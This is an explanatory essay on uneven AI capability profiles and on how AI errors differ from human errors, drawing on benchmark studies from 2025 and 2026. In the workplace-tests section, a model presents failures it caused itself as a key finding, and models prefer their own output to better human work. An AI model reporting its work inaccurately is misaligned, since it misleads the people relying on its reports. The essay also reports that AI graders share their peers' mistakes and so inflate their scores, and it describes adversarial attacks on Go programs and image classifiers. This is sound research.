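The two tests rank the three models in the same order, and the same is true of the three people. Across all six test-takers, however, the rank correlation between the tests is −0.54. Someone who had tested only the models would conclude that a single ability explains the scores on both tests, and would be badly wrong about how the models compare with people.

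Epoch AI's data are like the top half of this table. The models in them are mostly neural networks of similar design, trained on much of the same text by companies that want to do well on many of the same tests. Such models could easily share a pattern of strengths that people do not have.

### Claudiness

After removing the general component, Burnham found only one other component that stood out from what random data would produce, and it was borderline. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as doing the work of a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in a video game. They were negative for tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics.

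A colleague who saw the list recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" and thought it matched Anthropic's known priorities.

The effect is small, but Burnham used it to ask why the general component is so large. In what he calls the *deep* world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the *contingent* world, developers have to work on each ability separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay for the work on all of them.

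Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others general ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, and soon beat specialised programs at many different language tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same whether training generalises across abilities or each ability has to be trained separately. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, contingent case, because Anthropic's hard work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, though that data might also produce a lot of generalisation.

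The answer affects forecasts. In a contingent world, AI can keep improving at everything, but only while someone pays for each improvement. It would stay weak at any task for which nobody has bought training data.

It matters less for the choice between the subtraction view and the different-mind view, because a deep general ability doesn't have to be a human one. If Machine B's chips became twice as fast, it might improve at everything at once. It would then do twelve times as much arithmetic as a person and settle four times as many complaints, but its profile would be as jagged as before.

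The difference between the two companies was still visible a year later. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an overall index score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. GPT-5 scored about 20 points higher on the overall index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out roughly 14 months earlier. If the subject scores use the same scale, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about four months of progress at that rate. Differences of this size between AI models are real, but they are small next to the gap between 22 and 95 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

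### Putting people on the same scale

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure AI directly against people. It took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence and scored each out of ten, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

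These totals are now out of date, but the zero illustrates the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. Adding up the points lets strength in mathematics make up for the lack of lasting memory. Someone who thinks most jobs need all ten abilities might reasonably prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero on the same ten measurements.

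Another approach is to use the test results to work out how many scores are needed. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added human results to Epoch AI's single scale. Its researchers cautioned that a model level with an expert on that scale matched only the expert's accuracy on closed-ended questions, and they wanted more scales to show that models do not exceed experts at everything. By the end of August 2026 they had a version with four skills instead of one.

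In the four-skill model, each test-taker has four ability levels, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each skill. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty should get 62.5 per cent. One who is two units above it should get 91 per cent, and one who is two units below should get 34 per cent.

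Because benchmarks weight the skills differently, people can now do better on one and models on another. But the formula adds the skills together, so being very good at one skill can make up for being bad at another on the same test. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its skills at once, but could not get stable results.

The researchers included nine kinds of human test-taker, from an average person to a committee of experts. They chose a name for each skill by looking at which benchmarks depended on it most.

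| Skill | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Best AI models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above the average person, close to a skilled generalist, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hard questions in biology, chemistry and mathematics | Above all nine kinds of human test-taker |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects and freelance work | About level with a skilled generalist |
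| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on them |

AI models have uneven abilities. They outperform people most clearly on tests that reward breadth of recall. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81 per cent and people with doctorates in chemistry scored 43 per cent. That gap reflects how much chemistry there is to remember more than who would do better in a laboratory.

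A single scale also predicted the data much worse. When the researchers tested each version on scores they had left out, the total log-probability of those scores was about 1,000 higher with four skills than with one (standard error 33). This is strong evidence that one number is not enough when the test-takers include people.

The exact positions in the table are far less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different versions of the four skills unless the researchers assumed both that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last.

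Even with them, the human test-takers came out much worse at agentic tasks and somewhat better at puzzles in four of the ten final runs than in the other six. In those four runs, the best models were about to overtake every kind of human at agentic work but were still below the average person at fluid intelligence. Both sets of results fit the scores equally well, and the table shows the one from the majority of runs.

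The "average person" and the "expert" in these comparisons are also composites of different people. The "average person" was a crowd of online workers for one set of puzzles and three volunteers for another. The "expert" was a biologist for the biology questions, a chemist for the chemistry questions and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist for a mathematics test. No one person is that good at all of them. The comparison therefore makes human ability look more even than it is in any one person, and a model that is brilliant at chemistry and poor at something else may look stranger than it would next to a real chemist.

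### Profiles for the workplace

An employer who wants to use AI needs to know which tasks a system will fail at, and an overall score doesn't help much with that. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare such a score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85 per cent of all attempts, which is less useful than knowing that the athlete can reliably clear two metres. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes the rating method they adapted, likewise says that benchmark results do little to explain or predict how a model will do on new tasks.

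Prunty and colleagues chose 18 basic capabilities, such as working memory and understanding what other people think. A language model then rated benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability they required. Level 1 was a demand that most adults could meet, and level 5 was one that only a small minority could. The researchers could estimate how strong a system was in each capability by finding the level at which it began to fail.

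They profiled six AI systems in this way and found that their levels varied more between capabilities than between model families, so the six were uneven in similar ways. Since the levels roughly follow how many people could meet them, this unevenness counts as jaggedness. It also fits the suspicion that Epoch AI's correlations partly reflect what AI models have in common.

Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields which capabilities mattered for their work. The answers were surprisingly similar, and different activities relied on a shared core of capabilities. Job interviews rarely test that core, because employers can assume that almost any adult has it. Prunty and colleagues argue that the same can't be assumed of a machine, and that a weaker system that fails predictably may be much easier to use than a stronger one that fails unpredictably.

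However, their suitability scores have the same weakness as other weighted averages. They measure how well a system matches the capabilities that matter most for a task, but not whether it is good enough at any of them to do the task. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, but still want employers to run a trial.

### How fast a weakness can disappear

The games in ARC-AGI-3 exposed one of the clearest weaknesses of AI models in early 2026. A player sees a simple grid and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games require hardly any knowledge, so a model cannot succeed just by having read a great deal.

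| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports November's perfect score, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that month's Fable result. Another of Mowshowitz's November posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives ARC Prize's own figure of 70.3 per cent.

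The two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long. With the same trained network, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the other.

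OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple puzzle games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks. When OpenAI enabled two settings that let the model keep its reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

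This supports the subtraction view. The apparent blind spot in reasoning was largely a limit on memory, and lifting that limit removed most of the weakness. A person who forgot after every move how they had worked out the rules, and had only their own notes, would probably also do badly.

It is less clear that the model then played as a person would. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked the game in a shorthand it had invented. A very methodical person might do something similar, though most people just play. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the model has become outwardly more familiar in one respect, since it now wins the games that people win, but its efficiency is already outwardly strange.

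The results also make it harder to say what "the ability of a model" means. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard harness, which treats all models alike, but it may handicap a model designed to reuse its earlier reasoning. Someone choosing between the two would have to know which setup they were going to use.

A high score also doesn't require a general-purpose model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that anyone can run offline. That figure isn't strictly comparable with those in the table because the competition has its own conditions. Still, if a purpose-built system can do about as well as a leading model, success at unfamiliar games does not prove that a system would be good at unfamiliar things in general, and these scores are not enough to establish Burnham's deep world.

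### Tests on real work

In October 2026 Epoch AI also tested six AI models on 11 tasks of a kind its own researchers do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders used the same list of requirements they would use for an employee. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

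The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean 65 per cent of the work was done, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information.

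GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few words, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An inexperienced researcher might set the limit too low, but treating the resulting failures as a key finding is odd for a system so strong at mathematics.

Both companies had released new versions by the November round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models in that round met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts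 and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A gap of 17 points between two models with about the same index score suggests that one number doesn't capture everything important. Some of the gap may be due to luck or the graders' taste, since there were so few tasks. But another test of professional work put the same two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite poor results in software engineering. Both tests are sensible ways to measure useful work, and which model does better depends on which profession's work is tested, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

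### Whether the unevenness is fading or moving

Anyone still using a list of AI's weaknesses from late 2025 would think the unevenness was fading quickly. Very hard mathematics was one of the tests with a negative weight in Claudiness, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for that model on the same test. OpenAI's models used to trail at operating a computer. By September the company was claiming the best results in that area, and it reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on a newer and harder version of one of the tests. Software engineering has remained a relative weakness, so the difference between the two companies has changed but not disappeared.

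Some of the fading is an illusion created by tests with a maximum score. Machine B does six times as much arithmetic as a person but only twice as much of everything else. On exams set at human level and marked out of 100, it would get full marks in every subject, so its profile would look flat. As AI models pass the human level on more tests, their measured profiles will flatten even if their real advantages stay just as uneven. Only a test without a maximum score, such as counting the actions needed to win a game, can show whether a system is slightly or enormously better than people.

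Tests can also make AI look less capable than it is, because researchers look for tasks that AI cannot do and drop those that it can. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. ARC Prize openly designs each new benchmark around whatever gap remains between AI and people. Burnham suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention because of those results. However capable AI becomes, a list of tasks chosen this way will include failures until nobody can think of a task that AI cannot do.

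A fair measurement would need a sample of tasks chosen without regard to what is hard for AI, scores with no upper limit, and the same people taking every test. Repeating it every year would show whether AI's abilities were becoming more even. Nobody has done this, but the 410 employees' descriptions of their work are a step towards the first requirement, because they were about what the jobs involve rather than what machines can do.

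An AI system's weaknesses can fade without its abilities becoming equally strong, and this matters for the two views of superintelligence. A system becomes a superintelligence once it is well above people in virtually every ability, which is easier to imagine than it was a year ago because models have closed known gaps so quickly. To resemble a flawless human, its advantages over people would also have to be about the same size everywhere. The results so far show no sign of that. Models far surpassed people at recalling science years before they could match them at simple puzzles.

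The remaining weaknesses also follow a pattern. In September the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-solving, but in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Epoch AI's October results fitted that prediction well. They are also consistent with the weaknesses being contingent on how companies train models, because a company can train a model much more easily on tasks that a computer can mark.

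Learning from experience may be another lasting gap. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of their games at the basic difficulty. But that progress came from companies releasing better models. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which the same model plays a complicated board game repeatedly. There was little evidence that the model improved with practice, whereas most people would improve after a few evenings. GPT-5 had received its zero for storing new memories nine months earlier.

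## How AI errors differ from human errors

Two test-takers with the same score can get different questions wrong. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and AI models used the same search engine to answer 500 questions about 800 documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 82 per cent right, so a capability profile would show them as equals. But Gemini missed 54 questions that people got right, and correctly answered 53 that people missed. People had about half the answers after one search, while Gemini had about 12 per cent and caught up by searching many more times.

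If the subtraction view of superintelligence is right, the mistakes AI systems still make should mostly be ones that people make too, on the problems people find hardest. The different-mind view predicts that some of those mistakes should be on problems people find easy, even when overall scores are high.

### Error consistency

Comparing mistakes takes some care, because any two good test-takers will agree on most questions by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called *error consistency*, or κ (kappa):

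κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two test-takers agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected, and a κ of 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

Suppose a person gets 90 out of 100 questions right and a model gets 80. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, so the expected agreement is 74 per cent. If they instead agree on 82 per cent, κ is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. Both would then be wrong on six questions, compared with the two expected by chance.

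Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two test-takers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. In the example above, even if the model got every question wrong that the person got wrong, they would agree on only 90 per cent of the questions, and κ would be 0.62. A test-taker who never makes a mistake has a κ of 0 with anyone who does, so error consistency could not show whether a flawless superintelligence thought like a person.

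The measure also ignores which wrong answer each test-taker gives. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network takes it for a lorry, the measure counts them as agreeing. Even a κ of 1 would not prove that two minds work alike, since different methods can give the same answers.

### Mistakes that people and machines share

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Even people were only moderately consistent with each other about which pictures they got wrong, with an average κ of 0.33 between two people. Between people and a standard network, κ was 0.07. The researchers also tested a network modelled on the primate visual system. Its κ was also 0.07 with people but 0.71 with the standard network, so its errors were much more like the standard network's than like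 people's.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared newer network designs on distorted pictures, grouped by how much the distortion lowered human accuracy. Models that learn from pictures and text together made the most human-like errors across these levels of difficulty. On moderately difficult pictures, several models' wrong labels resembled people's nearly as much as people's resembled each other's. But no model came close to people's overall consistency with one another. Klein and colleagues had already reanalysed earlier results for 52 networks and found that the gap between people and machines was real, although many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. With 400 pictures, the uncertainty in a single κ spans about 0.2.

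Greater accuracy does not reliably make AI more humanlike. Networks used to match primate vision better as they became more accurate, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found on three benchmarks that the match had levelled off, and in some cases got worse, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. For vision, at least, this is the opposite of what the subtraction view would predict.

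The evidence from language and reasoning gives more support to the subtraction view. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday situations, such as someone turning on a stove, and found that changing a single word in a problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), language models made much the same kinds of errors as people on grid puzzles. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that people had got wrong in all three attempts. The study found no special trick in those solutions and suggests that the model was simply better at coming up with possible answers and judging them. If so, it solved them in much the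 same way as a better human puzzler would.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains very simple questions that need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People working with only pen and paper got 76 per cent of the mathematics and rule-following questions right and 84 per cent of the vision questions. Eighteen recent AI models got 98 per cent of the first group right and 83 per cent of the second. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects, which was among the models' weakest subjects.

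Part of this contrast comes from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. People also made mistakes that would invite ridicule if a chatbot made them. When a question asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four left one out or added one.

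### Mistakes that machines share

AI models often make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. The figure was higher for pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

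Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

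Some of this similarity must come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer can attract people and models alike, and neither leaderboard study had people's answers to the same questions, so the results do not show that models' errors are more alike than people's. Still, using models from several companies protects against error less than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

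Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another, because a checker that shares a misconception will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade written answers without access to the correct ones. It judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have definite answers, the small Qwen model had scored only 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

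A person and a model may make a better pair than two models. In the document test, κ was about 0.43 between models of similar accuracy but only 0.24 between people and Gemini 3 Pro. A manager who always knew whether to trust the person or the model would have answered about 93 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for either alone.

### How errors build up over long tasks

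Small differences in reliability become large ones when a system has to be right many times in a row. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra when each question needed one correct answer. When a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, the gap was 29.4 points.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) used this kind of build-up to compare people with AI models on long tasks, mostly in software. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. For each model, they divided the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent.

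If a system fails at a constant rate λ, every minute of a task carries the same risk, and the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). That chance is 80 per cent when t = −ln 0.8/λ = 0.223/λ, and 50 per cent when t = −ln 0.5/λ = 0.693/λ. The ratio of the first length to the second is 0.32, whatever the value of λ. A lower ratio means that the risk falls as the task goes on, so someone who has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

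GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about 0.3, close to the value for a constant rate. From GPT-4 in 2023 to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, the ratio stayed at about 0.2, while the 50 per cent length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The newer models' curve had the same shape as GPT-4's, but stretched over much longer tasks. For people, the paper gives a ratio of 0.04.

A *Weibull curve* shows how much these ratios matter. It gives the chance of success at length t as 0.5^((t/t₅₀)^k), where t₅₀ is the 50 per cent length and k is ln 0.32 divided by the logarithm of the ratio. k is 1 for a constant failure rate, about 0.70 for the recent models and about 0.35 for people. The paper does not report the percentages below, which are calculated from its ratios.

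| | Ratio | Success at a tenth of the 50% length | Success at ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 93% | 0.1% |
| Models from GPT-4 to Mythos | 0.2 | 87% | 3% |
| People | 0.04 | 73% | 21% |

If a model and a person can each do half of all one-hour tasks, on these curves the person can do about a fifth of ten-hour tasks and the model can do hardly any. The person is also more likely than the model to fail at a six-minute task.

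That last result is a reason to be careful with the human figure, which rests on only two measurements. People completed half of the tasks that were about 90 minutes long and a fifth of those that were 16 hours long. The 21 per cent in the table is for tasks ten times as long as 90 minutes, or 15 hours, so it is close to the second measurement. But the length at which people would succeed 80 per cent of the time, less than four minutes, is extrapolated from those two points. It is hard to believe that skilled people fail at one in five tasks that short, unless they had the wrong skills for some of them or did not try very hard.

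The ratio can also be low even if the failure rate doesn't fall as a task goes on. Suppose a system's failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its 50 per cent length is 1 hour for half of the tasks and 16 hours for the other half. Across all the tasks, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 40 minutes and 50 per cent of the time at about 3 hours, which gives a ratio of 0.22, close to the figure for recent models. A group of people with different skills would produce a low ratio in the same way. The finding that the models' ratio has barely changed is more certain than any explanation of the human ratio.

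Mineault and colleagues attribute the human advantage mainly to *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course when it goes badly. For example, they asked models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess positions with checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions were often illegal, even though the code had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer might have had trouble with the moving pieces, but would at least have made sure that the exercises worked. Mineault and colleagues expected later models to get this particular task right.

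Some researchers call metacognition and similar abilities *cognitive dark matter*, meaning brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behavior. A finished proof or program contains few traces of the doubts and abandoned attempts behind it. A model that learns mostly from finished work can therefore learn to produce such work without learning how people keep it on track. This would explain why the abilities that models lack are often ones that people hardly notice using. The explanation is still unsettled, and the researchers suggest testing it by training models on eye movements, brain recordings and the commentary of people who think aloud.

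### Go programs and rings of stones

By 2022, Go programs had been better than any human player for several years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a rival program to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reported that the rival won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. Human amateurs could easily beat the rival.

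The attacking program's best method was to let the Go program KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time per move made it harder to beat this way but did not fix the problem.

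KataGo misjudged whether a large group of stones could survive. In Go, this depends on how many empty points the group touches and whether it can make a safe shape. KataGo learned to estimate this by playing against itself, and large rings rarely came under attack in those games. Whatever rule it learned worked for ordinary groups but failed for rings. Human players learn the actual rule explicitly, and it applies to every shape, including rings.

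KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. The 2024 paper *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by some of the same researchers, tested that repair and two others: a different type of network and repeated training against new attackers. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

The attackers had a great advantage because they could practise against a fixed copy of their opponent. In that situation, the diagonal argument guarantees that a predictor has a blind spot, but not that a club player could see it. A flawless human player would not have lost those games, so in Go, at least, a system far better than people still had weaknesses that people do not have.

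### Images that mislead networks

Image-recognition networks have a similar weakness. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel of a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to notice, and a network that had recognised the panda classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial images*. To make one, an attacker calculates which pixel changes will push the network most strongly towards a wrong answer.

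A network that mislabels an altered picture of a panda may be relying on real patterns that people do not notice, rather than having failed to learn what pandas look like. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network would mislabel them, gave them those wrong labels and trained a new network on nothing else. To a person, the training set looked full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network did quite well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The faint patterns added to make a network see a cat must therefore be real signs of a cat that also occur in normal photographs.

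Image changes designed to fool neural networks can also slightly influence people. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that they showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither looked much like one. Slightly more often than chance, people chose the version altered to make networks see a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. The effect was far too weak to make anyone mistake a panda for a gibbon, but it suggests that human vision responds a little to some of the same patterns.

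Training networks on adversarial images has made them harder to mislead. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, which the best networks classified almost perfectly without an attack. They estimated that people would get only about 90 per cent of the attacked images right, because an attack on such a small image sometimes changes what it shows. The fair benchmark for the networks was therefore about 90 per cent rather than 100.

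Current models still have much more trouble with pictures than with text, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers in their test to visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. Objects that partly hid each other were a recurring problem. With more reasoning, the share of question families that Gemini 4 Carbon got right every time rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision. Lifting a limit on computation fixed most of the errors in mathematics and rule-following, but the visual errors mostly persisted, as the arrowhead illusion does in people.

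### Blind spots that come from training

If training produces blind spots, some of them should be predictable from the task a system was trained on. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, including Griffiths, tried to make such predictions in 2023 in *Embers of Autoregression*. The language models of the time had learned mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. As the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the model receives a passage with its last word missing and gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model so that the true word becomes more likely. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that such a model would favour probable text even where probability should not matter.

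One of their tests used a simple code that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with shifts that people rarely use. A person might also guess the end of a familiar sentence, but is unlikely to find one shift much harder than another.

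A year later, the same researchers tested o1, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It was much better at unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the letter code still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely messages to 47 per cent for the least likely.

Traces of the effect remain in late-2026 models. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. But the best models now make very few mistakes on simple tasks with letters, numbers and rules. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3 per cent of those question families right on every attempt. Developers now also train models on whether their final answers are correct, so next-word prediction is a less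 complete guide to their errors.

People, too, sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked. Psychologists have known since 1981 that most people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The Yale Review gives an example that looks less human, from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190. Several models did much worse when the researchers added irrelevant details like this one. Nearly every number in a schoolbook problem is meant to be used, so a learner that had seen many such problems might well come to expect that.

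### Judging a mind by its strangest mistake

Examples of leading models failing at something a child could do often spread quickly online, and Kelly and colleagues started their search for questions with such posts. How much a failure proves depends on how it was found. Suppose one system answers an easy type of question correctly 97% of the time and another only 10% of the time. If a tester asks a single question, a wrong answer is 30 times as likely to come from the weaker system. But if a thousand users each ask a question and one of them posts a failure, the post is almost no evidence of which system they were using, because both were practically certain to fail at least once.

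Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, because no finite system can achieve every goal in every environment. They conclude that such errors, including those researchers find by looking for them, do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. People find this hard to accept because inferring low intelligence from obvious errors works well for humans. Someone who cannot count the mugs in a picture, for example, is unlikely to be able to prove theorems. The same inference is unreliable for a system with a jagged profile of abilities.

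A single failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each question had three close variants, making a family of four versions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of answering a given version correctly on all four attempts. If its failures had been scattered at random, it would have got every version right every time in 0.938⁴ = 77 per cent of families. It did so in 80.5 per cent, so failing on one version made it only slightly more likely to fail on the others. The failures were not pure chance, though, because different models often had trouble with the same version. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three versions caused few errors. Something in that variant made them fail, although they could evidently do the kind of reasoning it required.

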